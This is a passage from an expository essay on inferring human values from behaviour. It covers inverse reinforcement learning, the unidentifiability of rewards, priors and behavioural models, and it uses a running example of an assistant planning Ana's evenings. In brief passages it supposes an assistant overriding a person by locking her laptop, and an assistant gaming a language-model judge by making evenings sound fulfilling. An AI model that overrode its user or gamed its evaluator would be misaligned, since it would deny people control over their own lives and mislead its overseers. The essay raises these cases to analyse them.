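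These are worst cases. Ana's behaviour doesn't rule out that she values a refusal at −997, so the designer has to exclude that implausible value by assumption. The strongest results also depend on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is no longer possible. Potential shaping still is, though, and Rawat and Rust show that hypotheses that differ by potential shaping can still predict different behaviour when the environment changes.

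Data from more than one environment can restore some of the lost tolerance. Rawat and Rust report a proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies their rewards up to a constant. Such demonstrations are hard to collect, so in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which dynamics to see next based on where it is most uncertain, which substantially reduced the number of demonstrations it needed.

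Extra assumptions can also make a recovered reward function usable in a changed environment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward function has a simple structure, with few changes over time or few underlying features. The rewards recovered from one grid world then produced near-optimal policies in two altered versions, one with blocked squares and one with sticky movement.

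Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot whose designers disabled two of its legs after training. A program trained to imitate demonstrations failed completely. Another, which had learned a reward function designed to separate the goal from the robot's way of moving, developed a new crawling gait. The proof behind that method holds only if each action's outcome is certain and rewards depend only on the state, so the robot's success doesn't guarantee the same for Ana.

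### Predictions that don't require exact preferences

Economists have a similar problem when they predict how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and because the rate has varied little, economists can learn little from past data alone about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel made most citizens better off, increased total revenue from cars and reduced carbon emissions.

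Economists call a prediction of this kind a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) treats identifying counterfactuals as a separate question from identifying a model's parameters, because the data may determine a prediction without determining the preferences behind it.

Suppose the government pays a shopkeeper a subsidy of 5 for staying open, in the same units as her rewards. If two hypotheses about her rewards differ only by potential shaping, adding 5 to both doesn't change the difference between them. They predict the same response, so we know what the subsidy would do without knowing which hypothesis is true. If the subsidy is instead 10% of her reward for staying open, the two hypotheses may predict different responses, because the 10% also applies to the part of the reward that her behaviour left ambiguous.

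Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust quote, proved that important classes of counterfactuals are robust to the ambiguity. They describe their results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that, in recent work, restrictions on preferences may narrow a counterfactual to a range when the data do not determine it exactly.

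*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) points out that fixing an anchor action's reward at zero is harmless in one-off choices but not when choices have later consequences. For example, setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state implies that doing nothing is equally pleasant in a good job and a bad one, which affects how much a person should want to move between them.

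Even an identified prediction may be too imprecise to be useful. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) studied airlines' decisions to enter routes, where one airline's payoff depends on what a rival does. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so the data contain little information about how American Airlines behaves when Southwest is absent. The most favourable comparison Liu and Lin could identify had an interval 52.7 units wide, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that span would take roughly 35 times as much information.

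Liu and Lin also point out that if we know a player's payoffs only up to a constant, we can work out their best response to a specified change, but not their absolute welfare. An assistant could therefore know which of two jobs Ana would prefer without knowing whether she would be happy in either.

### People who change their minds about the future

The results so far assume that people discount exponentially, so that a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, fits people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person with $k = 1$ who is thinking of joining a gym. She can buy a membership (a reward of −1), exercise one step later (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step after that (30).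 At either of the first two steps, she can go home instead, for a reward of 0.

Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A naïve person, in Skalse and Abate's terms, doesn't foresee this, so she buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't join. A resolute person joins and exercises because she sticks to her original plan.

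A second naïve person values buying the membership at 1, exercising at −1 and the benefits at 0. She likes owning a gym card and mildly dislikes exercise. She also buys a membership and goes home. The differences between her options at each step are the same as for the first person, so the two are observationally equivalent even if both make Boltzmann errors.

An assistant that plans for these two people with exponential discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$ has to treat them differently. For the first person, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9, so the assistant should get her to the gym. The second is better off going home with her card. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment with a limited number of steps, for any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The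 exception is when the two ways of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away.

This is a serious problem for the criterion, because the environment is the same, with no new job or client. The ambiguity becomes harmful only because the assistant plans more consistently than the person does, which many people would want an assistant to do.

### Knowing the uses in advance

To apply the test, a designer has to specify $g$, the use. This is feasible for a navigation app that recommends routes over a fixed road network. If a driver avoids the motorway, the app can recommend suitable routes without identifying whether she fears fast traffic or resents the toll. But if the government abolishes the toll, the right recommendation depends on her reason.

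A general assistant has no such list of uses. Its owner may ask it to plan evenings this week, compare job offers next month and choose a pension after that. Skalse and Abate show that each of the standard behavioural models leaves some ambiguity that matters once the transition probabilities change, so a designer using one of them cannot limit the assistant to errors that would be harmless in every possible environment.

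The guarantee is also strongest where it is least useful. Rawat and Rust note that one can always construct a reward function that fits observed behaviour perfectly by setting

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. This only restates what the person does, yet in the original environment it is observationally equivalent to her true rewards. A learned reward function can still improve on copying her there, because it can leave out her random mistakes. But the main reason for inferring values was to act well in situations she hasn't faced, and in those the guarantee lapses.

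A capable assistant may also create such situations itself. If it searches for vacancies, it might find the dull, well-paid job before any recruiter calls. The better it is at finding new options for Ana, the sooner it finds one where her possible motives would lead to different choices.

A designer could still use the criterion by limiting what the assistant may do. An assistant that may rearrange Ana's evenings but not accept jobs can safely confuse liking the work with wanting the money, and the designer can repeat the test before adding a new power. This works only if the list of permitted decisions is short enough to check and Ana's circumstances don't change much between tests. It also doesn't help if Ana works from habit, because that would already call for a different arrangement tonight.

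## Ruling out hypotheses by assumptions about human rationality

A designer could rule out the habit hypothesis by assuming that Ana does what is best for her according to her own values. The assistant would then arrange extra work. If the assumption is false, Ana loses 4 every evening, and no one can ever detect the mistake from her behaviour.

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong in accepting a hypothesis, and Manski applies the idea to decisions about public policy. In value learning, the risk falls on the people the assumption doesn't describe. A designer who assumes that people are rational is choosing to let the assistant misidentify the values of those who aren't. That may be the right choice, but a designer who adopts a standard behavioural model because it is easy to compute with has made it without examining it.

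### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about rationality. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is a planner, their term for a behavioural model, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the learner knows $\pi$ completely, so observing the person further would give it no new information.

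The learner still can't narrow down $R$. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into $\pi$: for example, the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Ana might love her work, hate it or care only about collecting stamps, and a planner that amounts to "work late, whatever you want" fits all three. Probabilities don't help by themselves, as the likelihood of the behaviour given the values shows:

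$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

This can't be calculated without $P(p)$, the probabilities of the different planners, and they can't be inferred from behaviour. The half-maximal bound on regret applies here for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply conclusions about what ought to be.

### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

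"Work late, whatever you want" is a contrived account of a person. Scientists usually deal with contrived theories by applying Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest theory that fits. Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he doubts that choosing them leads to good decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann object for a different reason, that the razor doesn't rule out the contrived accounts.

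They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Three absurd pairs are then about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and returns $\pi$ | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and works late anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, 0 otherwise | She wants to do exactly what she does |
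| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, 0 otherwise | She wants to avoid everything she does |

To see why, take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function outputs $\pi$, so a program for the pair becomes a program for $\pi$ with one short extra instruction. Another short instruction turns $\pi$ into any of the absurd pairs, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input. If these instructions have lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

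$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(\text{shortest pair}) + c_1 + c_2.$$

A more worrying pair comes from turning a sensible explanation upside down. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If Ana scores the three arrangements 10, 0 and 3 and chooses well, the reversed Ana scores them −10, 0 and −3 and always picks the one she scores lowest. Adding 10 to each of the reversed Ana's scores gives 0, 10 and 7, which makes her the mirror-image Ana from the argument about corrupted rewards. Describing the reversed Ana takes two extra minus signs. If an assistant arranges extra work for her because it believes she likes it, her regret is 10.

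Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones. The speed penalty doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its input runs as fast as $\pi$ itself. Penalising complexity in the reward function alone would favour the Ana who wants nothing, and penalising it in the planner alone would favour the other two absurd Anas.

### How far the argument goes

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like negation and picking a maximum have short programs. That seems fair, but "short" is imprecise. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. If two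 reasonable languages disagreed by ten bits about Ana and her reversed twin, our conclusion about what Ana wants would depend on which language we chose.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible pair must record which actions are mistakes and how serious each mistake is, information that the absurd pairs don't contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would have to give the size of every such effect.

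People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people differed over which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that judgements about rationality add information that $\pi$ doesn't contain.

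This part of the case is weaker than the rest. A sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest one that produces $\pi$. Something in Ana's head produces her behaviour, and it may well involve wants and imperfect plans. Nobody has found a simple theory of it, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since physicists have not completed their theory either. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, the absurd pairs and the reversed one would be nearly as simple.

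A reader's comment on *Reward learning summary*, a brief online statement of the same ideas, suggests a prior that favours competent planners. The prior would score each planner by its average reward across randomly chosen reward functions, on the theory that evolution favours planners that do well. This counts heavily against the reversed Ana, whose planner serves her badly whatever she wants. It doesn't rule out the Ana who wants to do exactly what she does. Following $\pi$ earns her the maximum reward at every step, so a perfect planner would return $\pi$, and a perfect planner gets the highest possible score. The prior also counts against the habit hypothesis, because a planner that lets habit override what she wants scores lower. For Ana, this prior is a milder version of assuming that she is rational.

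Evidence about what happens in a person's brain might do better than behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand so strong that Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but they would first have to interpret which activity in her brain amounts to expecting to win.

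### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't establish. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly infer one another's motives and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number would be enough for a learner to infer people's reward functions from data.

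*Reward learning summary* proposes drawing assumptions about human rationality from people's opinions about their own values, emotions and rationality. For example, Ana might say that she keeps meaning to go home earlier. The summary predicts that values will remain underdefined and open to manipulation even with such evidence, and that settling them will be closer to defining values than to discovering them. On that view, a programmer who corrects a learner's "error" about Ana is partly deciding what Ana values.

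Assuming that people are irrational also harms some of them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant serving an imperfectly rational person can gain by overriding her behaviour. They call this the "darker side" of the argument that a helpful robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational human. If Ana works late out of habit, the assistant could raise her score from 0 to 4 by locking her laptop at six o'clock. But if she stays late because she likes it, locking the laptop lowers her score by 10, and the assistant may interpret her protests as part of the habit.

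### What each further assumption buys

Economists have long had to decide how much to assume about the people they study. Manski's *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* restates his 2003 "law of decreasing credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Stronger assumptions also make the conclusion more precise, so economists are often tempted to use them.

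*Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy* (Manski, 2014) shows that the trade-off can be severe even if nobody makes mistakes. In its model, each person divides her time between work and leisure, and wants more of both income and leisure. Suppose a woman who could earn $150,000 a year full-time works 80% of the time. The current tax takes 15% of the first $50,000 and 25% of the rest, and the government proposes replacing this with a flat 20% tax.

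At her present hours, the flat tax would raise her take-home pay from $95,000 to $96,000. Half-time work would pay $60,000, less than the $61,250 she has already turned down for it under the current tax. She therefore won't switch to half-time. By the same reasoning, she will keep working at least two-thirds of the time, the point at which the two taxes are equal. But if she works half-time at present, this reasoning doesn't predict what she will do.

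Manski then simulated a population whose preferences he had chosen himself. A change from a progressive tax to a flat one would raise revenue per person from $7,652 to $9,211. He calculated what an economist who didn't know the preferences could conclude about revenue after the change:

| What the economist assumes | Revenue per person |
|---|---|
| Nothing about preferences, with data on wages but not hours | $0 to $18,969 |
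| People want more income and more leisure, with data on hours | $593 to $18,969 |
| Also, the mix of preferences is the same at every wage within each of two broad wage groups | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Also, everyone's preferences follow a standard formula, known as CES | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Also, everyone in a wage group has the same value for one parameter of the formula | None: the data contradict the assumption |

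Each assumption narrows the range by excluding some people. The CES formula excludes anyone who works longer as her net wage rises to a certain level, then less as it rises further. Even with that formula, the range includes the current $7,652, so the economist can't tell whether the change would raise revenue. The last assumption was false, and the data revealed this only because the assumption conflicted with how people behaved, whereas both accounts of Ana fit her behaviour perfectly.

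Ranking taxes by how well off they leave people requires knowing people's preferences, both to predict revenue and to measure welfare. Manski concludes that economists don't know enough about preferences to do this credibly. Most economists agree that higher taxes usually reduce work, but he suspects that this agreement may be an artefact of models in which hours worked can move in only one direction as pay rises. Early in the twentieth century, economists agreed on the opposite. He recommends collecting richer data, for instance by observing the same person at several wages or asking people what they would choose in various scenarios, though he expects this to solve only part of the problem.

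### Learning from choices that contain mistakes

A person's mistakes don't always prevent others from helping her. Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, study when choices contain enough information to select a nudge, which is a change in how a decision is presented that is meant to improve it without removing any options, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Their earlier working paper (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) compares two ways a shopper might choose among four products, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. In both cases, the shopper's true preference order is $c$, $a$, $b$, $d$.

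Suppose the customer is satisfied with either of her two favourites and takes whichever she sees first. She takes $a$ if the shop lists the products alphabetically and $c$ if it reverses the list. Her choice between $a$ and $c$ depends only on the order of the list, so the shop can't find out which order serves her best, however many orders it tries.

Now suppose she picks the best product on the first page of search results and turns to the second page only if everything on the first is unavailable. When $a$ and $b$ are on the first page, her choices as stock varies show that she prefers $a$ to $b$ and $c$ to $d$. When $a$ and $d are on the first page, her choices show that she prefers $a$ to $d$ and $c$ to $b$. Her two favourites must therefore be $a$ and $c$, so the shop should put those on the first page. It doesn't know which of the two she prefers, but it doesn't need to, because she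 will choose correctly between them herself.

Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will reveal the best presentation exactly when it would also reveal the person's true preferences, although the best presentation may become clear sooner, as in this example. They also identify a class of behavioural models for which choices never rule out any presentation. This class includes the easily satisfied shopper and people who choose between two options by taking the default. If Ana accepts whatever evening her assistant preselects, her acceptances are no evidence of what she wants, and an assistant that treated them as approval would be learning from its own defaults.

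Even when preferences are identifiable, finding the best presentation can take many trials. With $n$ options, the worst case is $n! - 1$ presentations, which is 23 for four options and 3,628,799 for ten. The shopper with two pages of results needs only two or three presentations.

These results assume that the shop knows how the shopper makes decisions. Both kinds of shopper sometimes miss the best product, so a designer could easily mistake one for the other, but the shop can learn to help only one of them. Benkert and Netzer suggest using evidence such as eye-tracking and browsing records to learn how a shopper decides. They also show that without any assumption about mistakes, choices can't establish that any presentation is better than another.

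### Models that are slightly wrong

No behavioural model will describe a real person exactly, so it matters whether a mostly accurate one is good enough. For each of the standard models, Skalse and Abate prove necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a person's behaviour can depart from the model before it leads to faulty conclusions about her rewards. These conditions depend on the kind of departure as well as its size.

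A small departure from the Boltzmann rule can do damage. Suppose a woman takes tea from a machine 51% of the time and coffee 49%. Under the rule with $\beta = 1$, she values tea more by $\ln(0.51/0.49) \approx 0.04$. But suppose the tea button is easier to reach, and accidents account for two percentage points of her tea choices. Without them she would take tea 49% of the time, so she prefers coffee by 0.04. The two-point error reverses her inferred ranking, which is the largest error possible on Skalse and Abate's scale. This hardly matters at the machine, but if an assistant relies on that ranking to order her next thousand cups, she loses about 40 units of value.

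A larger departure can be harmless. If her true $\beta$ is 2 and the model assumes 1, the model doubles every difference in reward in single choices like this one, without changing the ranking. Skalse and Abate also cite a somewhat encouraging experimental study, in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

Another approach is to assume only a limit on how badly people choose. Inference from a feasible set has usually relied on at least one demonstrator who acts optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace that person with several imperfect ones, and declare a maximum regret $\epsilon_k$ for each. A reward function $r$ stays in the feasible set if, for every demonstrator $k$,

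$$\max_{d}\; r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k,$$

where $d_k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less, and the maximum covers every possible way of behaving. Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions and never brings one back.

Working late leaves Ana 4 worse off if she does it from habit and 10 worse off if she is the mirror-image Ana. A limit of 3 therefore rules out both hypotheses. A limit of 5 keeps the habit hypothesis and rules out the mirror image, which is probably what most people would want. A limit of 10 keeps every hypothesis, so the assistant learns nothing.

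Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the optimum according to the learned rewards. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits a probabilistic behavioural model, it barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, they trained a small language model on examples from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method.

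These results are good for people who share a goal but differ in which skills they lack. The guarantee holds only if the declared limits don't exclude the true rewards. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. That works for arithmetic, where answers can be checked. For Ana, a held-out set of evenings would show more late work and couldn't reveal that the limit was too tight. Pooling her evenings with her colleagues' would also assume that they all want the same thing.

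Another problem is that the feasible set always includes a reward function that values everything equally, since such a function satisfies any limit. Kim and colleagues avoid this by choosing the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor baseline. This normative assumption is reasonable for skilled workers but doubtful for someone whose habits are worse than chance.

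### Borrowing judgements from language models

Language models might supply the missing normative assumptions, because they have learned from many descriptions of what people did, wanted and regretted. A chess champion who makes a weak move in a match for prize money has probably blundered, but if his opponent is his young daughter, he may be letting her win. A language model can use this context much as a human reader would, without anyone having to write out the assumptions.

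This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the assumptions come from text in which people have already interpreted one another. That makes the assumptions easy to obtain, but someone still has to decide whether to trust them. The champion is an easy case because nearly everyone agrees about him. Ana is a harder case because some writers admire long hours and others treat them as a symptom. How a model interprets her may depend on which of these writers it learned from or on how its developers trained it afterwards.

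Agreement with human annotators would therefore not be enough to test the proposal, since annotators can share a mistake about Ana. A test could compare the model's answers with what people say after trying both late work and free evenings, although their opinions may be unstable too. It should also count errors separately for unusual people. If 90% of those who work late every evening do so from habit, a model that always answers "habit" would be right 90% of the time but wrong about everyone who likes the work.

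The assistant chooses Ana's evenings and may also write the descriptions that the model judges. If its success depends on the model's verdict, it could learn to produce evenings that sound fulfilling, which is easier than producing evenings that are fulfilling. Keeping the two systems separate removes the model's own incentive to distort its judgements, but the assistant can still mislead the model.

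### Naming the person an assumption fails

A designer can make the choice visible by writing down, for each assumption, whom it excludes and what the resulting action would cost that person. For Ana's evenings, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Person it excludes | Resulting arrangement | Her regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana does what is best for her | Ana who works from habit | Extra work | 4 |
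| People who always work late do so from habit | Ana who likes the work | Free evenings | 10 |
| People who always work late do so from habit | Ana who wants the money | Free evenings | 8 |
| Ana's choices never cost her more than 5 | Mirror-image Ana | Not yet settled | Up to 10 |

The last assumption has the highest possible loss in the table, the same as mistaking enjoyment for habit, but it is still the easiest to accept because hardly anyone consistently chooses what she likes least. So the possible loss is only part of the case for or against an assumption. But a designer who has to fill in the second column can't describe an assumption as merely technical. The Boltzmann rule, for example, excludes people who make the same mistake every time, and Ana may be one of them.

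Some assumptions are harmless even if they are wrong. A designer who already assumes that Ana does what is best for her might also assume that she doesn't care about money. This rules out the hypothesis that she does, but even if that hypothesis is true, the mistake doesn't harm her as long as the assistant only plans her evenings. The designer has to change the entry for this assumption once the assistant is allowed to accept jobs on her behalf, because the mistake could then harm her.

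## Weighting the remaining hypotheses by probability

An assumption about rationality either keeps a value hypothesis or rules it out. A designer who thinks Ana probably works from habit, but might like the work, can express that view with probabilities but not with a list of exclusions. The Bayesian criterion gives each hypothesis a probability and accepts the errors with the smallest expected loss, which is the average loss across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

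Let $p$ be the probability that Ana likes the work, and suppose habit is the only alternative, with probability $1 - p$. Extra work has an expected score of $10p$, free evenings $4(1-p)$, and shorter hours 3 whatever $p$ is. Free evenings beat shorter hours when $4(1-p) > 3$, so when $p$ is below 0.25. Extra work beats shorter hours when $10p > 3$, so when $p$ is above 0.3. Between 0.25 and 0.3, shorter hours are best. The expected regrets give the same answer:

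| Arrangement | Expected regret | At $p = 0.2$ | At $p = 0.28$ | At $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | $4(1-p)$ | 3.2 | 2.88 | 2.4 |
| Free evenings | $10p$ | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Shorter hours | $1 + 6p$ | 2.2 | 2.68 | 3.4 |

At $p = 0.4$, habit is the more likely explanation, but the assistant should still arrange extra work. Ana loses 10 if the assistant wrongly gives her free evenings, but only 4 if it wrongly gives her extra work, assuming the two columns of the original table use the same scale.

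### Data that leave the odds alone

Bayes' rule tells us how evidence should change probabilities. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The last factor is the prior odds, the odds before anyone sees the data. The middle factor compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. Observationally equivalent hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so this factor stays at 1 however many evenings are observed. A designer who starts at $p = 0.2$ will arrange free evenings for Ana indefinitely, and one who starts at $p = 0.4$ will arrange extra work, even though both have read the same record and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

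The value of $p$ can still change if the data eliminate another hypothesis. Suppose the designer begins with three hypotheses: Ana likes the work (0.2), works from habit (0.3), or has a deadline in June (0.5). If she is still at her desk in December, the deadline hypothesis is ruled out and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.4 and 0.6. The odds between them are still 2 to 3.

Econometricians have proved general versions of this. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) notes that a Bayesian analysis is always possible under partial identification if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. It finds that, in the models it covers, the probability of values clearly outside the feasible set shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, while the probability density inside the set stays above a positive constant. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in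 Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives the large-sample form of the posterior, which is the set of probabilities after taking the data into account.

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) conclude in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* that a decision can depend on the prior on the partially identified part even with unlimited data, because the data never update that prior.

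### Where a prior could come from

The most defensible source for these probabilities is data about other people. If 35 of every 100 people who always work late like doing so, $p = 0.35$ is a sensible starting point, and the assistant should arrange extra work. But Ana belongs to many groups. If the figure for people in her profession is 20 in 100, the assistant should arrange free evenings instead. The figures alone don't determine which group to use.

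Someone also has to find out how many of the hundred like the work, and their behaviour can't show this, just as Ana's couldn't show whether she does. Even if a company has records of a million people who work late every evening, the share who like the work could be anything from none to all. Learning the share takes another kind of evidence, such as what people say after trying both late work and free evenings, plus an assumption that those who were willing to try both resemble Ana.

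Simplicity could supply a prior without any survey, but small differences in description length can change which arrangement is best. If the liking hypothesis takes as many bits to describe as the habit hypothesis, $p$ is 0.5 and extra work is best. If it takes two bits more, each of which halves its probability, the odds are 1 to 4, $p$ is 0.2 and free evenings are best. Switching from one reasonable programming language to another could easily change the difference by two bits. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed Ana is a further problem. If she and the Ana who likes the work were equally probable, and were the only candidates, each arrangement would have an expected score of 5 (using 0, 10 and 7 for the reversed Ana). The assistant would then prefer extra work only if it counted the few more bits needed to describe the reversed Ana, whose description adds a pair of minus signs.

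Under indifference, the policy of giving every hypothesis the same probability, the result depends on how the designer divides the hypotheses. With two hypotheses, $p$ is 0.5. But the designer could split habit into habit, fear of the boss, guilt and losing track of time. If all four make free evenings best by the same amount, there are now five hypotheses, $p$ falls to 0.2, and Ana gets free evenings because the designer split one hypothesis into four.

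### A uniform prior that takes sides

A practical system has to spread its probability over infinitely many reward functions. The idea goes back to 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask which prior to use when the designer knows only what the expert did.

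Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how each chooses from the feasible set. Best-case methods pick any reward function in the set and plan with it, which works if the pick is right. Worst-case methods pick the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. Average methods weight the reward functions and minimise the weighted average regret. Lazzati and Metelli prefer average methods because they find best-case methods too optimistic and worst-case methods often too cautious. They class Ng and Russell's rule of thumb as a heuristic, close to the best-case group.

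Averaging over reward functions requires weights. Equal weights on all possible reward functions won't work, because rewards can be arbitrarily large and the probabilities would not add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir instead gave equal weight to every reward function whose rewards all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this weighting favours some policies over others, even though it looks neutral.

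Their counterexample has two situations with two actions in each. Suppose a woman can stay in her present job or move permanently to another firm, where she can do either of two jobs. If the future counts almost as much as the present, the reward for the move itself hardly matters compared with the rewards of the three jobs. Under the uniform prior, each job is equally likely to be the best, so staying is best with probability 1/3 and moving with probability 2/3. The designer has therefore assumed, before observing her, that she is twice as likely to prefer moving. A full policy also specifies which job she would do at the new firm, even if she never goes there, so there are four policies. The two in which she stays have probability 1/6 each and the two in which she moves have probability 1/3 each, whereas a neutral prior would give each policy 1/4.

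For people who never err, this bias cancels out on average over randomly drawn environments, but it can still affect an assistant working in just one of them.

Lazzati and Metelli's alternative starts from the fact that any reward function under which the observed policy is best has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] + A(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the long-run value of situation $s$, and $A(s,a)$ measures how much worse action $a$ is than the observed action, so it is 0 for the observed action and zero or negative for the others. The new prior is uniform over reward functions with limited $V$ and $A$, whereas the old prior limited $r$ directly. For people who never err, the limit on $V$ also includes a correction factor that gives every deterministic policy the same total probability, so the four policies in the job example get 1/4 each.

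Whether this prior is less biased depends on what it should be neutral about. The new firm is offering two jobs, which is arguably a decent reason to expect a move, but this prior leaves that out. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that a prior that treats policies equally where the observer watched the expert can favour some of them where the assistant will act. They use the prior as a mathematical device to get a rule less optimistic than the best case and less conservative than the worst, and they don't claim that anybody's rewards actually follow it.

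### Planning for an average person

A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of individual rewards, so averaging its results over many reward functions gives the same number as evaluating it once with the average reward function. With $p = 0.4$, Ana's assistant can therefore act as if she scored the three arrangements 4, 2.4 and 3, although neither hypothesis assigns them those scores. Lazzati and Metelli use the term "reward centroid" for the average over the part of the feasible set that their prior covers.

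To calculate the centroid, suppose the assistant has seen Ana only on ordinary evenings, that she always chose extra work, and that she never errs. Under the prior, $V$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages 0. For the two arrangements she passed up, $A$ lies anywhere between $-C$ and 0, so it averages $-C/2$. Extra work therefore gets 0 and the others get $-C/2$. Adding $C/2$ and then dividing by $C/2$ turns these into 1 and 0. In a situation where the assistant has never seen her, such as a sabbatical, each of the same three arrangements is the best one with probability 1/3. $A$ then averages $-\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{C}{2}$ for each, which the same rescaling turns into 1/3.

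| Situation | Extra work | Free evenings | Shorter hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabbatical, never observed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Over ten evenings, extra work at the office is worth 10 and a sabbatical is worth 3.3, so the assistant has Ana work late. If the building starts closing at six, she can no longer do extra work there. Ordinary evenings are then worth nothing, so the assistant sends her on a sabbatical, even though it knows nothing about sabbaticals. It is also indifferent between free evenings and shorter hours, because she never chose either.

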